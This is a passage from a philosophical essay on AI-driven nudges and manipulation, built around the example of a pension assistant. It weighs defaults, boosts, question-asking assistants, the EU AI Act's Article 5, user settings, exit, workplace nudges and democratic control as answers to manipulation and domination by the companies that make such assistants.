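But Saghai's conditions concern what a person can do. The woman who never opens the pension app could open it, see the rate and change it in a few seconds. The default is easy for her to resist, but on the bypassing account it may still manipulate her. An opt-out also gives her little control over something she has not noticed. The maker would help her more by printing the new rate on her payslip each year than by making a one-tap opt-out even quicker.

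A further difficulty for Mills's argument is that even if people can resist a particular nudge, its maker still has the power to make the next one, and domination concerns that power. The maker decides whether customers can refuse with one tap or must telephone during office hours.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes experiments on the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. In the second experiment, the design favoured privacy. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds that people would choose it, and putting obstacles in the way of agreeing cut the odds of agreement by about 60%. Yet people reported feeling more in control of their data when the design obstructed one of the options. A company could therefore make it harder to opt out and still have its customers rate it well for respecting their choices.

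Mills could reply that a default with a difficult opt-out is no longer a nudge. That would save the claim that nudges do not dominate people, but it would not help the customer. She needs some assurance that the maker will not go beyond nudging her, and an easy opt-out today does not provide it.

### Reasons, skills and questions

Giving people reasons is the most direct answer to the complaint that nudges bypass reasoning, but reasons may not change what people do. In an experiment reported in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), an AI system explained its recommendations to people choosing among options that all suited their preferences. When the system stated plainly that one option was more sustainable, people chose it no more often than chance. When it presented the same fact using established behavioural techniques, 62–71% chose it.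 Participants were equally satisfied either way.

People may have understood the plain explanation and cared more about something else. But a maker that judges its assistant by how much customers save will conclude that the plain version doesn't work, and customers' satisfaction will give it no reason to hesitate.

An alternative is to teach people to make the decision themselves. Till Grüne-Yanoff, who made the republican case against nudging, and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call such measures "boosts". Unlike a nudge, which is meant to change what someone chooses on a particular occasion, a boost is meant to improve her ability to choose. For example, the pension assistant could teach the customer to compare the interest on her loan with the likely growth of her savings, so she can decide which to put money towards first.

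Boosts answer the manipulation objection well, because they work only if people understand and use them. They also reduce domination a little. The customer depends on the maker partly because she has forgotten how to do her own sums, and a skill she has learned stays with her if the maker changes the assistant or switches it off. But the skill does not give her back ten years of records, and the maker still chooses which skills to teach.

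Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that assistants should help people by asking questions, as a good philosophy tutor does. He thinks AI presents a dilemma, because people who refuse its help may find modern life too complicated to manage, while those who accept it may end up living by priorities that somebody else has built in.

His solution relies on what he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. Roughly, your judgement is in equilibrium if you would still hold it after considering the questions that matter to it. In one of his examples, you are ordering dinner on an app in a hurry and would normally pick fish and vegetables. The app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, and you order that instead for fear of missing out. The app has removed no options, but you would not have stood by this choice if you had stopped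 to think.

Koralus accepts that people can leave some choices unexamined. Someone who has stocked her fridge carefully can eat whatever she grabs first, because she would probably make the same choice on reflection. By this standard, a pension default is harmless if the customer would keep it after thinking about her loan, her age and her other savings, but worrying if she would drop it as soon as anyone asked her about it.

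An assistant built on this model would make sure she had considered the important questions, then let her choose a rate without trying to persuade her. Koralus admits that questions can manipulate people too. An assistant that asked how she would feel if she ran out of money at eighty, but never mentioned the loan, would be steering her as surely as any default. He also accepts that a tutor's opinions affect which questions the tutor raises. So he requires the assistant to aim at helping the user reach a judgement that will last, which is close to Klenk's demand that influencers care about showing people their reasons.

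Suppose the maker builds such an assistant and it works perfectly. Its questions lead the customer to realize that her loan is costing her more than her pension is likely to earn. She chooses a lower contribution rate and can explain why. This would be very hard to call manipulation on any of the accounts. But she still relies on the maker for her records, her tax return and the questions themselves. The maker could update the assistant overnight to sell products to her, or start charging her for each conversation, and she would have no way to stop it.

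Koralus seems to recognize that good questions are not enough, because he treats control as a separate requirement. He wants users to own their assistants, and to prevent unauthorized changes and dependence on outsiders for critical decisions.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Lawmakers can also ban manipulation outright. Article 5 of the AI Act has done so for some uses of AI since February 2025. Germany's regulator explains, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, that several conditions must all hold before the main ban applies:

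1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it has the same harm threshold. According to the Act's preamble, serious financial damage can count as significant harm.

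According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if a company never meant to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. This suits AI assistants, whose makers may let automated tests pick whichever wording works best. It also resembles Klenk's focus on how a system functions.

The official guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved a draft on 4 February 2025, and the text now in circulation is dated 29 July 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so companies cannot treat them as a definitive account of what the Act allows.

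The Bundesnetzagentur says the ban in Article 5 is meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", a reason any critic of manipulation could accept. Yet the ban's harm threshold exempts a good deal of manipulation. The pension assistant's warning about a £90 shortfall is correct and leads customers to save more, so it would almost certainly be legal even if the maker had chosen it with no regard for customers' reasons. The ban would be more likely to apply if the assistant tricked a customer into a rate so high that she could not repay her loan. The manipulation objection condemns even manipulation that does people good, like Irving's trick to keep Tonya from going back to her abusive partner, but Article 5 does not.

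Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but he doubts that it will prevent the damage chatbots can do over months or years of seemingly unimportant conversations, especially to people with mental illness. It would be hard to identify any one message as the cause. He adds that telling people they are talking to an AI may deepen their trust in it, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a label did not make people feel warmer towards their chatbot.

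A ban, unlike a promise from the maker, reduces domination to some extent. If regulators enforce the ban, the threat of a large fine is the kind of outside check that republicans want. The pension customer has less to fear from the maker's power to deceive her since the Act.

But her protection covers only the kind of misuse that Article 5 describes. A maker that fully complied could still drop the lowest contribution rates, charge for them or switch the assistant off. None of this would require a manipulative technique, and Article 5 gives her no say in whether it happens.

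## Remedies that change the power: user control, exit and public oversight

Article 5 leaves the maker of the pension assistant with powers that can be limited only if the customer can set the terms herself, switch to a better alternative, or rely on someone who can hold the maker to account on her behalf.

### Choices over choices

Schmidt suggests letting people decide whether and how others nudge them. An employer could ask each employee which contribution rate should apply if she does nothing next year. Schmidt calls such decisions "choices over choices" and thinks they give people more direct control over nudges.

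The pension customer might tell her assistant to raise her contributions by one percentage point whenever her pay goes up, but only after she has repaid her loan. She might also ask it to show gains and losses side by side. The assistant would still fill in a rate every year, and she might still accept it without looking, but it would be following her instructions, like the partner who serves dinner on smaller plates at her request.

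This is a good answer to the manipulation objection for any default she has chosen herself, because the rate reflects her judgement even in a year when she ignores it. It does less for a customer who never visits the settings page. The maker decides which settings exist, how to describe them and what applies to people who leave them alone, so it can also nudge customers' choices about nudges. How much this matters depends on how many people change their settings. In Pinar Akman's 2021 study of platform users in several countries, people said they often changed theirs. They may have overestimated how often, however, because people may remember the settings they changed better than those they left alone.

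An assistant would need more than a settings page to give its user the continuing control that the owner of the candy cabinet has. She would have to be able to see each default and style of wording in use and what it was for. She would also have to be able to revoke individual permissions, such as reading her payslips or filling in a rate, without losing everything else the assistant does. And the maker would have to tell her about changes early enough for her to refuse an update or leave before it took effect. Without notice, a customer who left the settings alone because she was happy with them would not know when to step in.

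Schmidt acknowledges that customized nudges have a drawback, since someone has to collect personal data. An assistant with data on the customer's debts can follow her instructions better. But the assistant's maker then knows more about her weaknesses, and she has more records to move if she wants to leave. Better settings can therefore increase her dependence on the maker.

### Settings that the maker can remove

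If the maker can withdraw the settings whenever it likes, the customer controls the assistant only with the maker's permission. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep such settings. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that customers often prefer more control, which gives companies an incentive to offer it. He points out that Apple lets people ask apps not to track them, and that many social networks let users mark posts as uninteresting.

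*Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which Facebook let some users turn off the algorithm that arranged their news feed and see posts in chronological order. These users spent less time on the site, posted less and interacted less with other people. Facebook makes its money from advertising, so it had good reason not to give everyone this control.

Both could be right, because Apple's setting mostly restrains other companies' apps, while Facebook would have been restraining itself. A maker that earned commission on pension contributions would be in Facebook's position, because it would lose money if customers used their settings to save less.

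Asking users what they want doesn't give them control either. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, describes a poll Elon Musk ran after buying Twitter in 2022, on whether he should step down as its head. He promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, 57.5% of them in favour, and some months later he handed over to a new chief executive. But Musk still owned the company, had chosen the question and could have ignored the answer, and the voters couldn't make him hold another poll.

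### When leaving is enough

Some republicans think competition can prevent domination. Hoeksema attributes this view to Pettit and to the political theorist Robert Taylor, who compares the situation to marriage. If both partners could easily leave and find someone else, each would have reason to treat the other well. Similarly, if the pension customer could move all her records to an equally good rival in a minute, the maker would gain little by charging her unfair fees or dropping the lowest rates.

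Exit frees a user from domination only if leaving is easy, she finds out about any misuse in time, and the rival she switches to does not have the same power over her.

The law could make leaving easier by requiring makers to hand over customers' records in a form that rivals can use. It might also have to stop makers from obstructing customers who want to switch. Hoeksema notes that under Musk, Twitter blocked links to Mastodon, a decentralized alternative. Giving up such services altogether is even harder. Hamilton argues that people can hardly avoid Google's data collection unless they stop using the internet, even for work. He adds that someone who quits social media still lives under politicians and laws that other people's use of it has influenced.

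Finding out in time is harder, because customers notice a new fee but not a change of wording. Schmidt argues that customers cannot control private nudges by leaving, partly because most of these nudges are secret. A company that loses customers also may not know why, and may respond with more aggressive marketing. More importantly, a successful nudge makes people buy or stay, so companies that use it gain sales. If the assistant's alarming messages kept customers saving, its sales figures would make it look popular. Exit is therefore a better defence against open interference than against manipulation, which people seldom notice.

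The last condition is that the rival must not have the same power. Akman found that many people already switch between platforms or use several at once, but most didn't know how Google and Facebook make their money. Many disliked having companies collect their data, but only 7% would rather pay for a search engine, and 10% for a social network, than use a free one on current terms. Hoeksema infers that a lack of competition may not be the main problem. Companies have little reason to give up a profitable practice if customers don't understand it or won't pay to avoid it.

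A defender of markets could say that people who know about the data collection and still prefer the free service have made their choice. Hoeksema replies with Pettit's point about the doctrine of free contract. Its supporters defended some appalling arrangements on the ground that nobody had been forced to sign, and overlooked the power that the contract gave to one side. Similarly, the pension customer is free to choose a different master, but every maker can change its assistant without asking her. Her freedom to choose would protect her much better if even one maker had given up that power.

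### Nudges at work

Leaving is especially hard for employees. Ruehle (2023), in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace*, examines a setting where people accept a manager's authority but have little control over how the manager uses it. Employees agree to take instructions in return for pay, and few would object if their manager set the office printers to black and white by default. But an employment contract is broad enough to allow many nudges that nobody mentioned before they were hired. Employees often cannot vote their managers out or avoid the company's software. They may also have careers, pensions and friendships that depend on the job.

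Ruehle gives the example of Humu, which sold customized nudges to employers. It used AI to analyse staff surveys and identify the changes in behaviour that would most improve employees' happiness, then encouraged those changes by sending individuals emails and text messages. Ruehle thinks the nudges on Humu's website look harmless, but she worries that the same data could reveal how to manipulate each person. She also describes ride-hailing drivers who try to log off and go home to their families, but get a message that two more rides would bring them up to last week's earnings.

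Rozeboom, whose work Ruehle discusses, would allow managers to nudge employees if the managers are open about it and stay within what employees could reasonably expect when they took the job. Ruehle objects that this gives employees no way to defend themselves. The drivers might know all about the message and have expected something like it, but still be unable to stop it.

Ruehle proposes that employers should have to justify a nudge before using it, with reasons that everyone affected could share. Employees would decide whether those reasons were good enough, and any who were not satisfied could demand a proper discussion, for instance in a works council, which might restrict the nudge. Most nudges would never get that far, since few employees would demand a discussion about something as minor as the printers. She would also let employees switch some nudges off individually, because some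 drivers might welcome a weekly target that others dislike.

This proposal improves on both exit and disclosure because it gives employees a say while they stay in the job. Ruehle accepts that an employer may consult staff only for show, or use its power to steer the discussion. She therefore wants the state to step in when employers refuse to justify their nudges or to deliberate, since employees could otherwise object only for as long as their employer chose to listen.

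Control of this kind wouldn't always prevent manipulation. Ruehle allows that employees might temporarily accept an otherwise problematic nudge if the extra revenue would prevent layoffs. They would control the nudge, but it could still bypass their reasoning when they were busy.

### What public control requires

Pension customers have no works council, but Schmidt argues that citizens can control the nudges their government uses. He takes his standard from Pettit, who requires "effective, equally shared control of the people". People must have some influence over what the government does, everyone must have an equal share in that influence, and it must move policy in a direction they favour, not just disrupt it.

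Elections alone do not achieve this. Schmidt also wants checks and balances, such as constitutional courts and independent regulators, and citizens who contest the government's decisions. Organizations that specialize in subjects such as health or consumer affairs do much of the contesting. Officials must answer such critics in public, with reasons that would be relevant to any citizen.

Schmidt thinks nudges suit this kind of control. They are cheap enough to introduce locally, where student representatives, trade unions or a hospital's ethics board can supervise them. Governments usually test them, which gives critics evidence to use. He cites an order by President Obama that encouraged the use of nudges but required cost-benefit analysis and public participation.

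All this makes a good case that democratic control of nudges is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular government has achieved it. Equal influence is a high standard, since a pension company, for example, can usually afford more lobbyists than its customers can.

### A manipulative nudge that voters approve

Suppose a country meets the standard. Its parliament considers a law requiring every pension assistant to warn customers about the £90 they stand to lose each month, because trials show that this wording makes people save more. Consumer groups give evidence, and the government publishes its reasons. Parliament passes the law, reviews it every year and can repeal it at any time.

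By Schmidt's standard, the law dominates nobody. But the warning still works by alarming people, some of whom would have chosen a lower rate if they had seen the gains and losses together. On the bypassing account, it manipulates them, and on the hidden-influence account, it manipulates anyone who doesn't know that the wording affects her.

Schmidt expects shared norms, such as respect for privacy and religious freedom, to help filter out nudges with illicit ends. Those norms would not stop this law, because helping people save for old age is a legitimate end and the objection is to the means. He also deliberately sets aside the question of manipulation. He excludes plainly manipulative policies, such as lying to the public, but keeps those whose manipulativeness people dispute, and asks only whether the remaining nudges involve alien control. That is a reasonable way to limit an article,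 but it means his defence of public nudging does not answer the manipulation objection.

A voter who supported such a law and remembers why may only be manipulating themselves, like the woman who sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast. But someone who voted against it never agreed to the trick, even though they had a fair share of control over the decision. Dowding and Oprea would probably be satisfied if the assistant explained the law and its purpose next to the warning. But that would change the message, and parliament's control over the law doesn't guarantee that change.

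### Using public nudges to contain private ones

Schmidt also turns the domination objection against those who want less public nudging. Anyone who objects to uncontrolled power should object to private nudges too. Gyms exploit new members' optimism about how often they will exercise, for example, and food companies use colours and pictures that make sugary products look healthy. His containment argument is that a democratically controlled programme of public nudging can contain these private powers and so leave people less dominated overall.

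A government could contain the pension assistant in several of the ways he describes. It could replace one of the maker's nudges with its own, as some countries have done with cigarette packets, by requiring every assistant to begin with an official table of what each rate costs and pays. It could regulate the maker's nudges, for example by limiting how far a default rate may rise in one year. It could leave those nudges in place and add its own, as Britain did with traffic-light labels for food. Or it could watch the maker and threaten to regulate.

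Schmidt gives two reasons for doing this. People would probably end up better off, because companies choose nudges that suit their shareholders. Fewer people would also be subject to a company's will, which matters apart from the results.

Some of these measures would reduce the maker's power more than others. An official table would take one decision away from the maker, but the maker could answer a rival message with a more persuasive one. A threat to regulate would work only while the maker believed it. The table would also help a customer compare the rates. If the government instead countered one alarming message with another, she might end up with a better rate without having thought about it any more carefully.

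Containment also gives the state more power, so it reduces domination only if citizens control the state. Hamilton describes how X (formerly Twitter) complied when Turkey's political leaders demanded that it censor some content before an important election. A government was limiting what a private company could show people, but this hardly made Turkish voters freer. Schmidt defends containment only where public nudging is transparent and under democratic control, so the case doesn't refute him, but it does show how much his argument depends on that condition.

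### Regulate the makers or replace them?

Hamilton and Hoeksema both use republican ideas to criticize technology companies, but they disagree about how much has to change. Hamilton wants to give people what Pettit calls antipower, the ability to hold those with power over them to account. He thinks companies should explain their algorithms' recommendations and make them easier to override. More importantly, he wants the people's representatives to regulate AI and citizens to be able to contest its decisions. Because the companies operate across borders, he thinks national governments will often be too weak, so he calls for supranational institutions like the European Union.

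Under such a scheme, the pension customer could see why the assistant recommended a rate, easily choose a different rate, and appeal to an outside body if the assistant treated her unfairly. The company would still own the assistant and decide most of what it does.

Hoeksema thinks regulation of this kind leaves people too dependent on private companies. He argues that explanations do little for people who cannot act on them, just as teaching prisoners how a lock works does not set them free. He also criticizes the European Union's digital strategy for still relying on markets and private ownership. He would prefer services that citizens own or share, such as member-run cooperatives, public services and a digital commons (resources that a community maintains for general use). Wikipedia is his best-known example of an alternative to the commercial platforms. He recommends that governments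 fund such projects long term and use them in their own work.

A member-owned pension assistant would address the domination objection more fully than Hamilton's proposals do, because its members would control the organization that writes the advice. They might still vote for the most alarming wording if it helped them save, so member ownership would not rule out manipulation.

Hoeksema acknowledges that cooperatives need members who will put time into them, and that they have to compete with commercial services that are free, easy to use and already popular. People who think of themselves mainly as consumers will probably choose convenience. He therefore thinks republicans must also encourage people to act as citizens online. That is a lot to ask of a woman who never opens her pension app, but she wouldn't have to attend every meeting if enough other members did and could act for her. Hamilton's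 approach requires less of her, since a regulator can protect inattentive people.

A country could do both. Regulation would protect customers who stayed with commercial makers, and a publicly funded cooperative would give the others an alternative where no company had the same power over them.

### A promise the maker can revise

For now, companies set many of the rules themselves because, as Hamilton explains, they innovate faster than governments can legislate. In one of his examples, OpenAI blocked Victor Miller's access to ChatGPT after he used it to create a chatbot that would run for mayor. In the other, Facebook set up a body, sometimes called its "Supreme Court", to help determine what users may say on the platform. Hamilton concedes that it may be reasonable to keep a chatbot from standing for office, but he objects that in both cases companies made decisions with public consequences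 and the people affected could do little to hold them to account.

The same is true of a company's rules against manipulation. Suppose the maker of the pension assistant publishes a rule that the assistant must help customers understand their options and never exploit their fears or inertia, and successfully trains the assistant to follow it. That would answer the manipulation objection well, even on Klenk's demanding account, as long as the maker cares whether customers see their reasons.

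But the maker wrote the rule, decides what it means and checks whether the assistant follows it. If profits fell, the maker could delete the rule and retrain the assistant a month later. Users are therefore still subject to the maker's power, even if the maker has good intentions and puts them in writing.

Publishing the rule lets journalists and customers compare it with what the assistant does, and the maker may lose business if they find a breach. But this deters the maker only when people are paying attention. It also gives the maker a reason to weaken the rule openly instead of breaking it in secret.

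An outside auditor could read the assistant's instructions and the test results behind each message, which customers cannot see. She could then ask whether the maker kept a wording because customers understood it better or only because they saved more. Applying Klenk's account would require this evidence. But an audit would not reduce domination if the maker could refuse her access, replace her with someone friendlier or ignore her report, because the maker would keep its power.

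An enforceable law could take some of that power away, so that customers would no longer have to rely on the maker's goodwill. It could make the published rule binding and forbid the maker to weaken it without a regulator's approval. It could let customers, or a consumer organization acting for them, sue the maker, and it could set penalties larger than any gain from breaking the rule. The law could also cover powers unrelated to manipulation. For example, it could require the maker to justify its decision to the regulator and give customers time to move their records before it closes the service or drops the lowest rates.

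Lawmakers would find it harder to prohibit every manipulative message, partly because they can't easily prove why a company chose one wording over another. So the customer could be well protected against the maker's power and still save more because the warning about £90 a month had frightened her.
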